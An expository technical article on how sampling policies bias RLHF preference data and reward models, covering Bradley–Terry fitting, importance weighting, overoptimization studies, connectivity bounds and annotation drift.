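# Collecting preference comparisons from a policy's own samples: sampling bias and density-ratio corrections

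## How is preference data collected from a policy, and what is a reward model fitted to?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators, who may be people or other language models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The responses in the comparisons usually come from the language model itself. As training changes the language model's output, the old comparisons become less representative of it, and the reward model scores kinds of responses that were rare in its training data. The standard statistical remedy for data from the wrong distribution is to weight each observation by a ratio of probabilities. Developers can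 also collect new comparisons or change how they choose the pairs.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. As of 2026, it is one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and developers of leading models run many rounds of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as the stage for teaching qualities that are hard to specify in any other way, such as style and subtle human preferences.

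### One round, from prompt to label

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model, viewed as this probability distribution, is called a policy and written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual way to collect preference data. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses, draw two responses to a prompt independently from the fine-tuned model, and ask an annotator which is better. Each comparison is recorded as a prompt, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. The policy that produced the responses is the sampling policy, $\mu$.

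For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated. According to Lambert, shuffling them into the dataset as separate examples made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI's researchers averaged the loss within each prompt. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons can therefore hold much less information than 100,000 independent comparisons would.

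In a toy example, one prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and an old policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The annotators compare only responses sampled from this policy.

### Scores from comparisons

To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has an unobserved score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference:

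$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. The reward model $r_\theta$ is usually a language model with an added output that returns a single number, and developers choose its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the logistic loss

$$L_\mu(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mu}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

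The loss is an average over response pairs, and the sampling policy $\mu$ sets the weights. Suppose annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with true probability $p$, and the reward model predicts $q$. With enough labels, that pair adds $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$ to the loss, multiplied by how often the pair occurs. This term is smallest at $q = p$, whatever the pair's frequency. Frequency matters when the model cannot fit every pair or has too few labels to do so. A pair that makes up 40 percent of the data carries 40 percent of the weight, and a pair that never occurs carries none. These frequencies, taken over unordered pairs regardless of which response wins, form the comparison distribution.

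Comparisons leave part of the score undetermined. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the short proof: add any constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, and it cancels in the difference,

$$\big(r(x,y)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y')+c(x)\big) = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C fit the data as well as scores of 10, 11 and 12. A developer therefore can't tell from a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another which response is better in absolute terms. Researchers who compare reward models have to set the zero point by convention, commonly by shifting the scores so that the starting policy's average score is zero.

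The Bradley–Terry model is also a strong assumption about annotators. It implies, for instance, that if most annotators prefer C to B and most prefer B to A, then most prefer C to A. Zhao treats the single score as a local approximation to a more complicated process, in which labels also reflect fatigue, instructions, expertise and real disagreement about values.

### Training the policy on the scores

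In the last step of the round, developers train the policy to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model they started from:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference. For a fixed reward model the problem has an exact solution, which Zhao derives with a Lagrange multiplier:

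$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The arbitrary constant $c(x)$ disappears into $Z(x)$, so it does no harm here. Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs the formula backwards: it fits the policy straight to the comparisons, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score, so that the policy doubles as the reward model.

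In the toy case, let the old policy be the reference, and suppose the reward model scores B above A by $\beta\log 6$ and C above B by the same amount. The exact solution is a new policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which reverses the old probabilities. Its KL divergence from the old policy is about 0.90. Small differences in score can produce this reversal. With $\beta = 0.1$, each gap is 0.18, which corresponds to annotators choosing the better response 54 percent of the time. The reward model has to estimate these small differences accurately, but the policy that supplied its training data produced C only one time in ten.

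### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

The problem in practice is overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring this with human annotators is expensive because each measurement of true quality needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held back a tenth for validation. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest, then optimised responses against these smaller models. Because the gold model can easily score any response, they could track this stand-in for true quality throughout.

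They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. With $d$ the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-$n$ followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ estimated from the data. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and decline. The KL penalty was little help: it worked like stopping early, and at a given divergence it brought no measurable gain in gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

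Noise in the learned score can explain part of the shortfall without any change of distribution. If the learned score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high learned scores also selects for positive noise. Gao and colleagues show that each unit of learned reward then brings only a fraction of a unit of true reward, equal to the variance of the true score divided by the sum of the variances of the true score and the noise. This fraction is always positive, so such noise can slow the gains but cannot reverse them. The gold score did fall, however, which suggests errors that grow or change as the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues attribute these errors to the shift between the responses the reward model learned from and the responses it later scores.

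Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment that isolates the effect of the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from one fixed policy and formed up to 300,000 pairs, leaving out pairs of identical responses. The best gold score they could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 percent. Their theory also implies that the optimal KL divergence from the policy grows only with $\log M$, so collecting more pairs from the same policy only slowly increases how far it is worth moving from it. The law has not been tested on the case that matters most here, because Aouad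 and colleagues reweighted or selected responses from the fixed policy rather than training a new one, and they leave adaptive collection of comparisons to later work.

The gold setup simplifies how preferences are labelled. A gold model is a single scoring function, so its preferences are consistent and there is no disagreement between annotators. In the main experiments of both papers, the response with the higher gold score always wins. With such labels, the logistic loss keeps falling as the reward model's score gaps widen, which is why Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models afterwards. The setup does reproduce the situation of a small model being trained to imitate a more complex judge.

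### On-policy data, covariate shift and importance weighting

Comparisons are on-policy when both responses come from the policy currently in training,

$$y,\,y' \sim \pi_{\text{current}}(\cdot\mid x),$$

and off-policy when the pair comes from any other distribution. A second distinction concerns timing. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates offline RLHF, where developers have only a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, where they add new ones as training proceeds. The two distinctions overlap without coinciding. An offline dataset from the starting model is on-policy for the first update, and online comparisons become off-policy as soon as the policy changes again. How soon depends on the schedule: in the experiments of Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, new comparisons arrived after every pass through the training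 data in one setting and after every training step in the other.

Statisticians know the underlying problem as covariate shift. The inputs change their distribution while the relation between input and label stays put. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in age and background, although the same symptoms indicate the same disease in both. In RLHF the input is a prompt with two responses, $z = (x,y,y')$, and the label is the annotator's choice:

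$$p_{\text{source}}(z) \neq p_{\text{target}}(z), \qquad P_{\text{source}}(y\succ y'\mid x) = P_{\text{target}}(y\succ y'\mid x).$$

The second half is plausible if annotators judge the text without regard to which model wrote it. It fails if a later round uses different annotators or new instructions, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct the resulting change in the labels.

Where it holds, an average over one distribution can stand in for an average over another. For any loss $\ell$,

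$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{target}}}[\ell(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{source}}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(z)}{p_{\text{source}}(z)}\,\ell(z)\right],$$

provided the source gives some probability to everything the target can produce. This is importance weighting, and the fraction is the density ratio. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits both the covariate-shift assumption and the weighted loss to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work of 2000.

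The toy case shows the arithmetic for single responses. For these, the density ratio is the response ratio, which is the target policy's probability of the response divided by the sampling policy's. Response length is a convenient quantity to average.

| Response | Old policy | New policy | Response ratio | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 100 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 200 |
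| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 400 |

Responses average 160 words under the old policy and 310 under the new one. Weighting each length by its response's density ratio and averaging under the old policy gives $0.6\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 100 + 0.3\cdot 200 + 0.1\cdot 6\cdot 400 = 310$, the new policy's average, without sampling from the new policy. A comparison involves two responses. If the sampling policy produced them independently, the comparison's density ratio, called the pair weight, is the product of the two response ratios.

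### Biased for which policy?

A set of comparisons is biased only relative to a target policy, the one on whose responses the reward model should be accurate. The old policy's responses give an unbiased estimate of its own average length, but they underestimate the new policy's average by 150 words. A target policy that gives A, B and C equal probability has an average of 233 words, which the same sample underestimates by 73.

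The reward-model loss behaves in the same way. Write $\theta^\circ$ for the parameters that minimise the expected loss on the starting policy's pairs, and $\theta^*$ for those that minimise it on pairs from a later policy $\pi$. Ackermann and colleagues observe that, by definition,

$$L_\pi(\theta^\circ) \ge L_\pi(\theta^*),$$

and that equality is typically assured only at the first training step, when the two policies are the same. More labels from the starting policy bring the fitted model closer to $\theta^\circ$, so they cannot close any gap that remains. The inequality allows the gap to be zero, however. A shift in the pairs always changes the weights in the loss, but whether it changes the best-fitting scores depends on what the reward model is able to represent.

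Developers can choose among several target distributions of responses on which the reward model should be accurate. The current policy is the natural target for the next update. A developer who cares about the end of training might prefer the optimal policy, which maximises the penalised objective under the true scores, but cannot sample from it in advance. A reward model meant for reuse with other language models needs to be accurate on a broad set of responses, including many that the current policy would seldom write. On-policy comparisons give an unbiased estimate of the loss under the current policy, but not under the other targets. They need not be the best choice even for improving the current policy. Feng and colleagues show that with ordinary sampling from that policy, the direction that most reduces the reward-model loss can differ from the direction that most improves the policy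 under the true scores.

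## Which comparisons does on-policy sampling produce, and which does it miss?

When a developer draws two responses independently from a policy $\mu$, the chance of getting $y$ first and $y'$ second is the product of their probabilities. The same pair can also come up in the reverse order, so

$$P(\{y,y'\}\mid x) = 2\,\mu(y\mid x)\,\mu(y'\mid x)\ \text{ for } y\neq y', \qquad P(\text{repeat}\mid x)=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)^2 .$$

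In the toy case, the old policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new policy reverses them:

| Pair | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| A and C | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B and C | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Same response twice | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A pair of identical responses carries no information, because its score difference is zero whatever the parameters and it adds only the constant $\log 2$ to the loss. Discarding these pairs saves annotators' time but leaves the proportions among the other pairs unchanged. Sampling from the new policy would pair B with C six times as often as sampling from the old policy does.

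Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so in practice the product law matters mostly for kinds of response, such as refusals or answers with numbered lists. Suppose one percent of a policy's responses are of some kind. Among 100,000 comparisons, about 1,980 pair a response of that kind with one of another kind, and only about 10 pair two responses of that kind. The reward model can learn from these whether the kind is good on average, but they provide almost no evidence about which responses within it are better. If training then raises the kind to half of the policy's responses, a quarter of the new policy's pairs will contain two responses of that kind.

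Good responses are often rare at the start of training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that when high-reward responses are missing from the comparisons, the data may not identify their true reward. DPO's loss then has no explicit gradient to make those responses more likely. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that researchers first collected comparisons in repeated rounds because their reward models had too little data on high-scoring responses.

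Developers sometimes draw the two responses from different policies. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes having annotators compare responses from two model variants, with varying sampling temperatures, to make the pairs more diverse. With one response from each of two policies $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the frequency of a pair of distinct responses $y$ and $y'$ is $\mu_1(y)\mu_2(y')+\mu_1(y')\mu_2(y)$. Taking one response from each toy policy makes A and C the most common pair, at 0.37, and cuts repeats from 0.46 to 0.21.

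### How much information one comparison carries

Frequency is only part of what determines the precision of the fitted scores. Suppose each response has a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$ and a score $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Let $d=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$ be the feature difference, $p=\sigma(\theta^\top d)$ the probability that the annotator prefers $y$, and $a$ the label, equal to 1 if the annotator does and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood $\ell$ of the label is the logistic loss with its sign reversed, and its derivative is

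$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=(a-p)\,d .$$

The Fisher information measures how sharply data pin down the parameters. It is the expected outer product of this derivative with itself, and since the label has variance $p(1-p)$,

$$I(\theta)=p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top .$$

The information matrices of independent comparisons add. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use their sum to compute a confidence interval for each pair's score gap. For a neural reward model, the gradient of the score difference replaces $d$, and the result holds approximately near the fitted parameters.

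In the toy case, the gap between two responses is estimated less precisely when the policy rarely samples them as a pair. The true A–B and B–C gaps are both 0.18, so $p(1-p)$ is close to its maximum of one quarter for every pair. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from the old policy, about 60 compare B with C directly. Subtracting the A–B gap from the A–C gap gives a second, indirect estimate of the B–C gap. Combining the two estimates gives a standard error of 0.16, almost as large as the gap itself, and the fitted model ranks B and C in the wrong order about 14 percent of the time. The A–B gap has a standard error of 0.10, and the model gets that order wrong about 4 percent of the time. If the 1,000 pairs are drawn from the new policy instead, the figures for the two gaps swap.

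### What happens as the policy sharpens

Training often concentrates a policy on fewer kinds of response. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies of this in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where training raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but can lower the chance that at least one of many succeeds. This evidence comes from a related kind of training, but Wolf and colleagues warn that in RLHF, too, continuing to train the latest policy from round to round may collapse the variety of its responses and leave later rounds with nothing to optimise. If the toy policy's probabilities sharpened to 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, 82 percent of sampled pairs would contain the same response twice.

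With real text, a sharpened policy produces near-duplicates, which make a label less informative, and responses of similar quality, which make it more informative. For a fixed feature difference, a label is most informative when annotators split evenly, and it then carries 2.4 times the information of a label on a pair they split 88 to 12. Zhao and Jun make this argument for labeling near-ties when a developer chooses from a fixed pool of pairs and wants to know which response in each is better.

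The feature difference, however, enters as a square. Take a single feature with weight $w$, so that the score gap is $wd$ and the information about $w$ is

$$d^2\,\sigma(wd)\,\big(1-\sigma(wd)\big).$$

As the two responses become alike, $p(1-p)$ rises towards one quarter but $d^2$ falls to zero, so the information also falls to zero. Halving a small difference cuts the information to about a quarter. Information is highest at a score gap of 2.4, where annotators choose the better response 92 percent of the time. A pair with a gap of 0.2 carries about 2 percent as much information. Two essays that are equally good for different reasons are worth comparing, because the label shows how annotators trade one merit against another. Two paraphrases of the same essay are just as hard to separate, but comparing them gives almost no information because they differ so little.

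The theory in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) requires that, for every direction in which the comparisons should determine the parameters, each prompt has two candidate responses that differ in that direction. If the candidates are all near-duplicates, some directions remain undetermined no matter how many labels the developer collects.

Han and colleagues also simulated a case where the reference policy strongly favours a few items and the true rewards are close together. Sampling pairs from that policy gave poor results that hardly improved with more labels, and sampling uniformly from all pairs did better. They drew the two items in each pair without replacement, so comparisons of an item with itself cannot explain the poor results. The simulation did put policy sampling at a disadvantage in one respect, because the rewards were generated independently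 of the policy and a rare item was as likely to be the best as a common one. A fine-tuned language model presumably puts more probability on its better responses.

### Margin and connectivity

In Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, two quantities govern how well a reward model ranks a target policy's responses. The first is the margin, the true score difference $\Delta_{r^*}=r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')$. A fitted model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in that difference is smaller than the margin. The second, connectivity, limits the error itself:

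$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_Q(f-g)} .$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the reward-model class, $\tilde P$ is the comparison distribution and $Q$ is the target policy. The variance is computed within each prompt and then averaged. The infimum is over pairs of reward models, so connectivity is close to zero if some pair agrees on nearly all the collected comparisons but disagrees about the target policy's responses. The labels then provide little evidence for choosing between the two models.

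For on-policy data, the ratio is 2 for every $f$ and $g$ if responses never repeat, because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Leaving out the repeats in the toy case raises it to 3.7. Connectivity drops to 1.3 when the comparisons come from the old policy and the target is the new one, and the two reward models that are hardest to tell apart differ mainly in the gap between B and C. By this measure, independent on-policy draws have no blind spot relative to the policy that produced them. Their weakness is that a sharpened policy's responses have similar scores, so a small error can reverse their order.

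For a well-specified reward-model class with scores between $-B$ and $B$, Pukdee and colleagues bound the error after $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb E_{Q}\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r^*})^2\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\,C_n,\qquad C_n=\frac{1}{c_B}\left(\hat{\mathfrak R}+M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

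The term $\hat{\mathfrak R}$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the class can fit random labels, and $M_B$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The constant $c_B=\sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))$ is the factor $p(1-p)$ for the most lopsided pair the class allows. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound. A second bound brings in the margin. For some constant $D$, the share of target pairs that the model ranks correctly is at least

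$$\sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr_Q\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\right].$$

Lowering the threshold $k$ counts more pairs but increases the subtracted error. These bounds indicate whether a change in the data will raise or lower accuracy, but they are too loose to predict the accuracy itself. With scores between $-5$ and 5, the factor $1/c_B$ alone is about 22,000.

To test the role of connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues built a synthetic problem with 16 items and a known score function, and varied where the losing responses came from. They drew losers with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha r^*)$, for $\alpha$ between $-16$ and 16, and adjusted the winners so that the correct scores stayed the same. With $\alpha=1/\beta$, this is the formula for the KL-penalised optimum with a uniform reference, so positive values imitate a policy that training has concentrated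 on good responses. Estimated connectivity was highest, at about 4, for $\alpha=-0.5$. It fell to 0.49 at $\alpha=4$ and 0.006 at $\alpha=16$, and was also low, at 0.03, for $\alpha=-16$, where nearly all losers were bad. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but was not always good when connectivity was high. Because the target distribution was uniform over all items, the experiment shows that scores learned from a concentrated policy's comparisons rank the full range of responses badly, but it does not test how well they rank that policy's own output.

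In a separate test, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order raised accuracy, mostly when there were few labels. Increasing the connectivity did not help when margins were very small.

The same team then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model was a linear function of fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The test comparisons came from one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, with new labels from a strong reward model.

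| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two safety-oriented datasets, which is consistent with its much higher connectivity to the test comparisons. But PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity of all and still slightly outperformed HH-RLHF. With only four datasets, which also differ in prompts and annotators, we can't tell how much each factor matters. It is also puzzling that UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set is below 0.001, since Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity for general test comparisons so that it equals 1 when the training and test distributions match. Connectivity is a worst case over thousands of feature dimensions, and a sample of this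 size probably estimates it badly.

### The drift in annotation records

For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators labelled more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and marked how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". As Meta sampled from successively better models, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good responses. Over the same period, Meta also asked annotators for progressively harder prompts, and the average response grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last.

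The reward models also did worst on near-ties. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 percent of the "better" pairs, 60.9 percent of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7 percent of the rest. Average accuracy can therefore change when only the mix of labels changes. With these accuracies, the model would score 66 percent overall if the four groups were equal in size, but 62 percent if they made up 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the data, from strongest to weakest preference.

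Meta's researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without exposure to the new model's responses, and they collected fresh comparisons before each round of tuning. More recent figures show how large the loss can be. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a character chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a reward model on all the comparisons available at each of four dates in 2024 and tested it on every batch. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the model agreed with annotators who judged completed conversations:

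| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model's accuracy fell by 15 points on a batch less than a month newer than its own. On conversations that annotators held with the chatbot, its accuracy fell from 60.8 percent on its own batch to between 50 and 51 percent on later ones, where guessing would score 50 percent. Harder comparisons probably don't explain these drops, because the December model did about equally well on all four batches.

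A slowly changing policy doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern, though. Almost all of the September model's loss came at the first new batch, with no further decline over the next two months. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch contains relatively distinct preference patterns. They kept the annotation guidelines consistent, but the prompts came partly from live traffic, and the product gained image generation during its deployment. The pairs weren't purely on-policy either. Some responses came from a pool of models and others from prompts that asked a model to rewrite an answer, and a filter removed pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. The table therefore measures the combined effect of new responses, new prompts and a changing product.

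Relying on the reward model too far from its data hurt the chatbot's twelfth version. The reward model scored that version's responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7 percent of user traffic, well above the usual range, but on only 43.7 percent of internal traffic. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and they afterwards kept predicted win rates below 65 percent.

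## When does the sampling policy change the reward model that is learned?

If reward models trained on pairs from two different policies would differ even with unlimited labeled pairs from each, the difference is bias. Whether this bias occurs depends mainly on whether the reward-model class is well-specified, meaning that some model in it reproduces the true preference probabilities, or misspecified, meaning that none does.

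### The loss as an average divergence

Suppose annotators prefer one response in a pair with probability $p$ and the reward model predicts $q$. The pair's contribution to the logistic loss splits into two parts:

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the annotators are, and the reward model has no influence on it. The remainder is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities $p$ and $q$. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues average over the comparison distribution $\tilde P$ and obtain

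$$L(\theta)=C+Z\;\mathbb E_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x,y,y')\,\|\,q_\theta(x,y,y')\big)\Big].$$

$Z$ is the probability that the two sampled responses differ, which is 0.54 for both toy policies. Neither $C$ nor $Z$ depends on the reward model, so the sampling policy affects the fit only through the weights $\tilde P$ gives to the pairs.

If the class is well-specified, some $\theta$ makes every divergence zero, so the minimum average is zero whatever the weights. Every minimiser therefore predicts the right probability for each pair that the policy compares. Since the logistic function is one-to-one, it also gets the score differences for those pairs right. For example, let the true scores of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2, so that annotators prefer B to A 73 percent of the time, C to B 73 percent and C to A 88 percent. The pair A and B makes up 67 percent of the old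 policy's distinct pairs and 11 percent of the new policy's, but both datasets lead to scores of 0, 1 and 2, up to an additive constant.

This conclusion requires coverage, but the data need not include every pair. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine the gap between the scores of A and C. If the policy never produced C, the data would not determine C's score. Language models give every response some positive probability, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, so unlimited labels would eventually cover every response, but a real dataset is not guaranteed to.

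If the class is misspecified, no $\theta$ makes all the divergences zero, so fitting trades errors on some pairs against errors on others. The learned model is a projection, meaning the member of the class with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences. Because $\tilde P$ defines this average, changing the sampling policy can change the projection.

Pukdee and colleagues used synthetic data to check that training leads to the projection. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to this target in both versions, with root-mean-square errors of 0.10 for the original preferences and 0.07 for the altered ones. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the original version and 6.6 in the altered one.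 The experiment did not vary the sampler, so it does not show how far the projection moves when the policy changes.

### A cycle that no scores can reproduce

Suppose that annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to unlimited comparisons from each toy policy gives these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted to the old policy's pairs | Fitted to the new policy's pairs |
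|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 70% | 64% | 34% |
| B preferred to C | 70% | 34% | 64% |
| C preferred to A | 70% | 52% | 52% |

With A's score fixed at zero, fitting the old policy's comparisons gives scores of 0.08 for C and −0.58 for B, so the order is C, A, B. Fitting the new policy's comparisons gives 0.66 for B and 0.08 for C, so the order is B, C, A. Each fit breaks the cycle by reversing the pair that its sampling policy compares least often, which is B and C for the old policy and A and B for the new one. Each order summarizes its own policy's comparisons better than the other order does, but neither is a better account of the annotators' preferences.

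### Fitted scores and average win rates

The compromise has a simple description when every response has its own freely adjustable score. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The right side is the average rate at which $y$ beats a response drawn from the sampling policy, which voting theorists call a Borda score. The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts, and it rises with $r(y)$. If the loss has a finite minimiser, the fitted scores therefore rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores, even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo, who, like many later authors, assumed that the model was correct.

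In the cyclic example, the win rates against the old policy are 56 percent for C, 54 percent for A and 40 percent for B. Against the new policy, they are 60 percent for B, 46 percent for C and 44 percent for A. These figures count a response's comparison with itself as a tie. If those ties were excluded, A would win 60 percent of its comparisons under the old policy and C would win 57 percent, even though the fitted scores rank C above A.

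A response's win rate depends on its opponent even when its score does not. With true scores of 0, 1 and 2, B wins 62 percent of the time against the old policy and 38 percent against the new one. The fitted scores stay the same because the well-specified model predicts both win rates correctly.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use the win-rate equation to prove that misspecification always makes the fit depend on the sampling policy. If the best Bradley–Terry model for a policy $\pi$ predicts the wrong probability for some pair $y$ and $y'$, then another policy with the same possible responses leads to different scores. They construct this policy by halving the probability of every response except $y'$ and adding the probability removed to $y'$.

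The toy example illustrates why this works. The scores fitted to the old policy are wrong about B and C, so C can serve as $y'$. The constructed policy has probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55. B's true win rate against it is 55 percent, but the old scores predict 37 percent. Scores fitted to the constructed policy must predict 55 percent, so they must differ from the old ones. The theorem claims that the gap between B and C changes, but the proof shows only that the gap between B and at least one other response changes. The proof also shows only that some policy changes the scores, and training need not produce that policy.

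### Limited capacity, disagreement and cycles

A reward model can be misspecified because it has too little capacity. Suppose the true scores are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent, but the reward model's score is just a coefficient times the response's length. The responses have 100, 200 and 400 words. Under the old policy, most comparisons are between A and B, where the longer response tends to win, and the fitted coefficient is +0.13 per 100 words. Under the new policy, most are between B and C, where the longer response tends to lose, and the coefficient is −0.24 per 100 words. The first reward model therefore scores C highest and the second scores A highest, although B is the best. A reward model that fits a separate score for each response would recover 0, 1 and 0 from either dataset.

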